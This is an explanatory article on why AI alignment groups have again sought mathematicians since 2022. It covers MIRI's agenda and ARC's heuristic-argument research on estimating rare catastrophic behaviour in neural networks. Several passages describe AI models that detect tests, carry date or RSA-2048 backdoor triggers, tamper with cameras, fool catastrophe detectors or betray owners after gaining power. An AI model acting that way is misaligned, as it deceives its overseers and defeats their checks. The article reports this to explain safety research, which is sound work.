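# Renewed demand for mathematicians in AI alignment research since 2022

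## Background: what alignment research is and why it came to hire mostly engineers

Alignment research is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become very capable. In 2013 one of the field's oldest institutes began recruiting mathematicians and logicians, but by 2021 alignment groups were short of engineers who could build, train and test machine-learning models. Since about 2022 a few groups have again looked for trained mathematicians, and researchers disagree about how much the field needs them.

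### Networks, training and testing

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as an image or text, is represented as a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights. f_w(x) denotes the network's output on input x when the weights are w. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the output is a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and w is a list of billions of numbers.

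Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example, and a training program adjusts the weights to lower it. For a language model, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The training loss L(w) is the average over all the examples, and its gradient ∇L(w) records how fast it rises as each weight increases. In gradient descent, the program replaces w by w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size, and repeats this many times, usually with a small batch of examples at each step. Quite different weights can fit the same examples equally well, so a developer who knows the loss does not yet know which procedure the network has learned, or what it will do with an input unlike the training data.

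The usual way to estimate how often a network fails is to run it on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source as those the network will receive in use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 3 in 10,000. They cannot rule out a rate of one in ten million, at which a system that answers a billion questions a day would fail a hundred times daily.

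The assumption that tests resemble real use is less secure than the arithmetic. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, describes a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities. The tool passes its tests because the test problems rely on the same substitutions as the training problems, but it fails on boundary cases such as a zero denominator. A worse problem is that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned. If a network can recognise a test and behave differently in one, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in deployment.

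Interpretability research tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs from its weights and intermediate values, and it is far from finished. According to Levine, safety practice relies on reading the chain of thought, the text that a model produces while it works through a problem. Investigators relied on such transcripts after AI agents hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, but newer models can increasingly reason without leaving any.

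Mathematicians see an opportunity in these gaps because a proof or a calculated estimate might cover inputs that no tester tries, an idea that predates large language models.

### MIRI and alignment as a problem of mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, started in 2000. Its founders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to hasten smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Bourgon (2024). Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment, which it called the "Friendly AI" problem. For some years it mainly built communities and did outreach. In early 2013 it cut back on outreach and made mathematics its priority.

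MIRI (2013) divided the field's open questions into philosophy problems, which were too confused for anyone to state clearly, and mathematics problems, which researchers could state exactly. It hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics problems. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a MIRI blog post from that November, used the study of causation as a precedent. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others formalized the question with graphical models, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds.

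Part of MIRI's reasoning was that good philosophical and strategic research was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a well-defined problem and enjoy it without sharing the institute's worries. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of it appearing online.

One example from these years is a problem that MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an AI that acts only when it has proved the action safe, and that is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule. The statement □φ means "there is a proof of φ" in a standard system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. To trust its successor in general, the AI would have to prove □φ → φ for every safety claim φ that the successor might rely on; that is, that φ is true if the successor can prove it. But by Löb's theorem,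 which strengthens the self-reference argument behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ already proves φ. The AI can therefore vouch only for conclusions that it could have reached by itself, which removes much of the reason to build a successor.

The theorem also has a more encouraging use, which participants developed at a three-week MIRI workshop in April 2013. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and let FairBot be the program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be the statement "both cooperate".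 If φ has a proof, each program can prove that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates itself. The system therefore proves □φ → φ, and φ follows by Löb's theorem. The result applies to programs that search through proofs of unlimited length, which neural networks do not do.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014) gave the full argument for such work. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that even extensive testing, backed by intuition, could not justify confidence in such a system, because it might find plans that its programmers had never imagined. As a small-scale example, they cited a search algorithm that was set to make an oscillator and instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from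 nearby computers. They wanted a formal understanding of why a system should be expected to work. They compared this task to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is too large to build, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify trusting a practical chess program.

Since nobody in 2014 had a working design for a smarter-than-human machine, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that almost any such machine would face. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself, make decisions, assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. They left out program verification, saying that an active community was already studying it, though later proposals for guaranteed safe AI bring it back. Choosing general problems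 was a sensible way to start early, but its success depended on whether a theory of ideal reasoners would still apply to whatever people eventually built.

Recruitment followed the agenda. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) lists tutorials in many cities and, as possibilities, cash prizes and advertisements in *Notices of the AMS*, which is widely read by mathematicians. It also describes MIRI as the only place then offering full-time jobs of this kind.

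### The turn to engineers

MIRI began seeking engineers before large language models gave other alignment groups a reason to. In 2017 it was looking for "exceptional software engineers" (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*). Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that the institute had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to its new directions. These involved looking for foundations for AI other than gradient descent and building software to test intuitions. Much of the software was written in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to logic. MIRI also continued its mathematical agenda.

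Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares judged that the newer project, begun in 2017 and mostly unpublished, had "largely failed". He was referring to that project rather than to the mathematics, and he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory.

The mathematical programme ended later and for different reasons. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave to continue as independent researchers, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That December, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The institute now put its main effort into persuading governments and the public that frontier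 AI research must stop. MIRI's retreat is therefore poor evidence for favouring engineering over mathematics, since its leaders lost hope in both and said they dropped the mathematics for lack of time.

Elsewhere the change came with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Jones (2021), an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that the field had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield". Researchers had previously only been able to predict what might go wrong with advanced systems, but now they could run experiments on a real one. GPT-3 was weak but surprisingly broad in its abilities, and it plausibly already had some of the faults of its successors. The experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, which few people in AI safety knew how to handle.

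Jones therefore proposed that the entry test should be whether an applicant could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. The list of helpful extra skills included mathematics only as numerical computing, alongside security and infrastructure. Jones had heard of the same shortage of engineers from several other safety organisations, and thought the division between researchers who invent and engineers who implement was dissolving at every industrial laboratory, because even a prototype now took serious engineering. This is an employer's recruiting pitch, so it is fairly direct evidence of what employers wanted in 2021, though a survey would be better. Jones still saw a place for theory, and wrote that experiments should never be the whole of the field.

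### What counts as demand

In this report, demand for mathematicians means paid posts, grants and prizes for which mathematical training is a stated requirement or the main qualification. An engineering job that happens to go to someone with a doctorate in topology does not count. The definition is narrow because two other things are easily mistaken for demand.

In 2013, mathematicians were interested in alignment research, but there were few jobs for them. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute received 227 serious applications to its research workshops between June and December. It found 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. The year's five workshops had 35 participants, of whom 15 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. MIRI expected to make two hires as a result. It ended the year with five full-time staff, one of them a researcher.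 MIRI called itself the only employer in the field, yet it could offer very few salaries even at the height of its enthusiasm for mathematics, so any "return" of demand starts from a low base.

The other is the supply of open problems. Levine ends each section of the 2026 survey with at least one problem that a mathematician could work on without experience in AI safety, and keeps more in a public repository. One of them returns to FairBot. Given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, how long must the shortest proof of P be? A good bound would show how far two FairBots with limited search must look before they cooperate. The question is still open more than two years after MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team. A list of such questions shows that there is work to do, but not whether anyone will pay for it.

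Since 2022, three lines of work have sought people with mathematical training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, develops heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates of what a network will do. These estimates rest on default assumptions and are revised when someone points out further structure. Researchers in singular learning theory (SLT) study how networks acquire their internal structure during training. They use the geometry of SLT, which is Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to combine a model of the world, a precise safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue this aim.

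People disagree about whether this kind of mathematics can work on the large networks that companies train, and whether it can do so soon enough to affect how companies build and use them. Supporters point to failures that sampling cannot find. Some sceptics expect experiments to give usable answers sooner, while others doubt that anyone yet understands the problem well enough to state the right theorem.

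## Explaining neural networks with heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it do so. In a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who doesn't think to change the date won't see the model fail, but it will fail routinely once 2032 arrives. ARC therefore hopes to deduce the probability of such behaviour from the network's weights.

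The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a catastrophe detector C, a program that outputs 1 if the output of a network M is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from some distribution D. One search process adjusts D to raise this number, looking for circumstances in which the network misbehaves, while training adjusts M to lower it. Both need a good estimate of the number, and sampling cannot supply one when catastrophes are rare. (The network might also learn to fool the detector, a problem that ARC treats separately.)

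Suppose, though, that someone finds that the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold together. Suppose also that the structure of M and D shows that the conditions are independent, and that each holds with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need roughly 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate this probability by sampling directly, but only about a million inputs to estimate each of the three probabilities separately.

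ARC admits that the example is simplistic. The estimate also depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often multiply probabilities without being able to prove that the events are independent. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this habit precise. Their rule is to estimate the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how X and Y are related, and to revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule earlier.

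Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests there are infinitely many pairs.

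The same reasoning gives the same count for pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, parity raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate again, and all the known corrections together increase it by about 30%. A proof would have to rule out every further correlation, whereas a heuristic argument accounts only for those that someone has noticed. Heuristic arguments are therefore much easier to find than proofs, but they remain open to revision.

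Christiano and colleagues reviewed a sample of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since nothing prevented them from judging their own arguments generously.

The rule also works on computer programs. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any produces all zeros. But if one treats the inputs to each operation in the function as independent, the output bits come out as evenly random. Each input then has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A neural network is also a long series of simple operations, so ARC hopes to analyze it in a similar way.

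To formalize this habit, Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a quantity X and any set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). With no arguments, it returns a default. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict on a statement until it has a complete proof.

Christiano and colleagues wanted such an estimator to have six properties. It should return c for any constant c. Its estimate for aX + bY should be a times its estimate for X plus b times its estimate for Y. It should respect proofs, so that a proof of X ≥ 0 can force the estimate for X to be at least 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. When no argument connects X and Y, its estimate for XY should be the product of its estimates for X and Y.

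Simple estimators fail to meet these requirements. For example, one candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, it gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Those four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, because a correct observation can make an estimate worse until another offsets it.

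### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's researchers get their reason for thinking that networks have explanations of this sort from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect someone to find out why.

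The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a version that one could in principle refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which shuffle strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random shuffle each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The probability that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that causes it. A simple example is a circuit that flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

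ARC conjectures that a fast checking program can recognise all such structure. For every circuit with the property, some short string of advice would make the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no such string would. (Here "fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow at most as a power of the circuit's size.) If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Roughly, NP = coNP would mean that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof of this. The 99% figure lets the checker make some mistakes, as a heuristic argument can. ARC's researchers say they would like to know if the conjecture is false, because they might then lose faith in explaining networks and change direction.

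Even a proof would leave a large gap. A short explanation could exist and still be impossible to find in any reasonable time.

### Matching sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no clear test of whether an estimate was good enough. ARC then adopted one, the *matching sampling principle*. Write f_w(x) for the network's output, as before. The first version of the principle is that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights w there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of w, such that for any tolerance ε:

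1. G takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error of G's estimate of the average output is at most ε² times the variance of f_w(x), which is the error one expects from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because π could just contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input c and requiring G to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation can't contain a separate answer for every c, so it has to describe something general about the network.

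A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why deduction should always keep up with sampling. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the real average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples reveal the difference. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, π can specify the resulting correlations. If instead only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of the 1,024 possible cases happen to give 1, π can specify which bits matter and G can use its time to check all 1,024 cases. ARC expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

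Practical use also requires a way to find the explanation π. In ARC's "train and explain" version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the explanation by tracking each change to the weights, taking no more than a constant multiple of the training time. If the multiple were one, this would double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small burden compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

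The third requirement has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule covers the network, its parts, and anything complicated derived from them. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, and G then runs 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should use those results only for the 100 inputs tested, and answer 100/2ⁿ until there is a reason to expect the same output from the others. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is checking, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

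Whether an estimator counts as mechanistic depends on the inference it draws from the parts of a system it examines. Winer allows it to choose those parts at random, so a ban on random numbers, though easy to define, would not capture the distinction. Nobody has found a way to tell from an algorithm's code what kind of inference it draws. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on particular cases for the principle to guide their work. They can prove that a given algorithm is as fast and as accurate as sampling, but they have to use judgement to decide whether it is mechanistic.

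### Carrying a distribution through a network

The most developed method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in an appendix in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Sets of several quantities also have joint cumulants, the simplest of which is the covariance. For a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, every cumulant above the second is zero, so a short list of cumulants describes a distribution as a Gaussian plus corrections.

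Consider one neuron that applies the common activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let its input Z be a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X = ReLU(Z). Then:

- the mean of X is ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399;
- the mean of X² is ½, by symmetry, because the mean of Z² is 1 and the positive half of the curve contributes half of it;
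- the variance of X is therefore ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

A similar calculation gives a third cumulant of about 0.326, so X is clearly not Gaussian. None of these calculations required running samples through the neuron.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such outputs, all independent and each with weight 0.1. Multiplying a quantity by a weight v multiplies its k-th cumulant by vᵏ, and the cumulants of independent quantities add. The sum therefore has mean 100 × 0.1 × 0.399 = 3.99, variance 100 × 0.01 × 0.341 = 0.341, and third cumulant 100 × 0.001 × 0.326 ≈ 0.033. The variance is the same as before but the third cumulant is ten times smaller, so the sum is closer to a Gaussian. This is an instance of the central limit theorem, and it explains why the method does best on wide networks, where each neuron adds up many terms.

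In a real network the outputs are not independent, because they depend on the same inputs. The algorithm in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, therefore tracks joint cumulants up to some maximum order K. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain layered network described earlier.) It begins with the known cumulants of the inputs. At each multiplication by weights, it updates them with the many-variable form of the rule above. At each activation function it has to approximate, and it does so with a Hermite expansion, which rewrites the function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the expansion begins

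ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

A combinatorial formula that sums over diagrams then gives the cumulants of the outputs. The process repeats at every layer, and the estimate is the first cumulant of the final output.

The number of terms needed in these sums depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated. If two inputs are standard Gaussians with covariance ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …. Between different neurons, ρ is usually of order 1/√n in a network of width n. At n = 256 that is about 0.06, and the first term gives nearly all of the covariance. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1 and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, by expanding both the activation function and its powers. When K is odd, they also carry one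 extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants.

The error analysis showed that these corrections were needed, though an engineer might have found them by trial and error. When Wu and colleagues removed them as a test, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider, and the method no longer performed as well as sampling.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* places the algorithm in a larger family that ARC calls deduction–projection estimators. These estimators perform one step of a calculation exactly, simplify the result before it becomes unmanageable, and then move to the next step. ARC has used other estimators in the family to estimate, for example, the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity related to the determinant that is very hard to compute.

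### What the method achieves on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that their method can run faster than sampling by a factor of n, the width of the network. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs, each of which takes about n² operations, so its running time is of order n²/ε². The new algorithm takes time of order n/ε².

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, Gaussian inputs, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. The squared error tolerance, ε², must be at most of order 1/n² but may not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For looser tolerances, the proof shows only that the new algorithm matches sampling. The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem does not guarantee a good estimate for each individual network. Because the number of layers is fixed, the theorem also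 does not reflect the effect of added depth, which hurts the new algorithm more than sampling.

The proof does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to do so. They used ReLU in most of their experiments, on networks up to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion samples through each network.

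At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, usually by a factor of 10 to 100 and sometimes by more. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4, although in theory it should outperform sampling again in a wider network. Quasi-Monte Carlo, an established technique that spreads the samples out evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

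These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often runs more slowly than sampling, because nobody has yet seriously tried to optimise the code.

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs takes. Sampling at that budget is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it beat all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

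The estimates can also guide training, since gradient descent works on them as it does on an ordinary loss. Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The hope is that a network trained this way would learn to avoid a rare disaster that never occurred in its training data.

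### From random networks to trained ones

Safety guarantees are needed only for trained networks, since random ones do nothing useful, but training undermines the method. A random network's departures from a Gaussian are mostly of low order, so the rest can be safely dropped, but in a trained network particular high-order departures can matter a great deal because training has selected for them. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights and identifies which departures to track. ARC expects this step to be much more difficult.

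In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights is trained. ARC also studies very small networks in which all the weights are trained. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of these, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. Those it has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

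The smallest neural network that ARC analysed has 10 weights and compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ differ from one region of inputs to another. ARC showed that in most regions the answer is always right. In two regions, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong on a small fraction of inputs. These make up about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, of all inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. Finding this error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

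ARC also has a stricter test called *surprise accounting*, which adds up the improbability of the facts in an explanation that had to be checked by inspection. For this network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC counts the network as fully understood.

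The researchers exploited approximate symmetries to roughly match sampling on a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers, but they failed on one with 432 weights that takes ten. They worked out the role of five of the larger network's 16 hidden neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far with one position left out. But most of the others were too densely connected for this, and small errors in the approximations built up. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. By comparison, the random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights.

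An earlier experiment used trained language models, though very small ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) tried to estimate how often transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, would produce a given rare output. They tested importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output and then corrects for having favoured them. They also tested methods inspired by ARC's ideas, which fit a probability distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolate from it. These methods did worse than importance sampling.

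### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. ARC supported him in writing posts explaining why and drew attention to them.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was how to decide what to explain. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" for a reason that lies in American history rather than in its weights, so an explanation of the network has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it is useless for safety. In early 2025 ARC hoped that an automatic process with a limited computing budget would explain the important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could set up such a process. If a model has learned both that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, without ever connecting the two, a process that rewards deep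 explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never get to any deception by the model.

Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and accepts only facts about the outside data as given. In chess, for example, an estimator should be able to deduce how much a network's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and more accurately than by playing out games. A method that prefers simple facts about the data could accept "Obama follows Barack" as given, but not "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Unimportant details no longer take up space needed for other parts of the explanation, because the estimator deals with them as it runs for longer.

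This answer to the objection commits ARC to more, because it can no longer call a hard case unexplainable. Christiano granted that this makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. It also makes failure easier to recognise, since chess and other formal systems supply exact tests. So far, though, the largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concerns one of the two uses that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned for its explanations. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If they later show it because someone has tampered with them, the explanation for the picture has changed, and the anomaly detector should raise an alarm.

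But harmless new situations change explanations too. If a thief sends tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the AI honestly defeats them with robots of its own, it is unclear whether the diamond is still there for the usual reason. ARC's researchers agreed that there would be some false alarms, though Matolcsi expected many more than they did. One proposal was to delete parts of the AI's plan and see whether the cameras then contradict each other, since half-finished tampering leaves one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi pointed out that an AI which protects the cameras from a thief would also fail this test, because deleting half of its actions would let the thief reach half of the cameras. And if an AI had only ever behaved well to gain power, it would still be acting for its usual reason when it betrayed its owners.

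ARC has no answer to these points yet. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it was mostly "on the back burner".

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi examined the other use, which ARC's case begins with. Suppose that a network misbehaves on any prompt that is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue, and studying the weights won't reveal that correlation because it exists in the world. ARC's position was that an estimate needs to be only as good as the network's own implicit expectations. Matolcsi considered this reasonable in principle, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't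 explain what it meant.

The method fails for some triggers even in principle. An AI could behave well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that no one had factored it when Matolcsi wrote. Any input distribution a developer can construct gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

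He also asked for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could end that way that he thought it clearly impossible to add up their probabilities reliably. The later results on random networks weaken the general claim that nobody can deduce the probabilities of rare events, but they do not address this example, which involves a trained model and human language.

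Another ARC researcher argued that a theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if neither of the planned uses succeeds. After some discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic application will have to deal with facts that come from real data.

### What is still missing, and ARC's odds

Winer lists four things that ARC's plan needs, plus anomaly detection, which he treats as optional. ARC has the beginnings of one of the four, the estimators. Another is a way to identify structure as training adds it to the weights. Winer calls ARC's thinking on this half-baked because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He says that finding good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

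ARC plans to observe the training process because the finished weights may not be enough to explain the network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights hid its workings in the same way, analysing the weights after training would be hopeless in the worst case.

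Estimators must also handle real inputs. So far they mostly assume a distribution with a known formula, but what people type into a chatbot has no such formula. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples while treating the network mechanistically, arguing that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to us. For instance, if the inputs come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from the data and deduce the rest. ARC had spent very little time on such problems.

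The last missing piece is a precise statement of what counts as good behaviour. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. MIRI began with a similar aim, hoping to turn a philosophical problem into a mathematical one.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. That would mean automatically and efficiently finding explanations of trained models, including models trained on real data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot, all before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20%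 to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

These estimates come from someone who chose to lead the project. Matolcsi, who recalled colleagues giving 10–20%, would have put the chance much lower. Still, both Christiano and Matolcsi think the full plan will probably fail. Christiano argues for pursuing it anyway because existing safety methods may also fail and few other groups are working on a replacement.

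### The mathematics that the work uses

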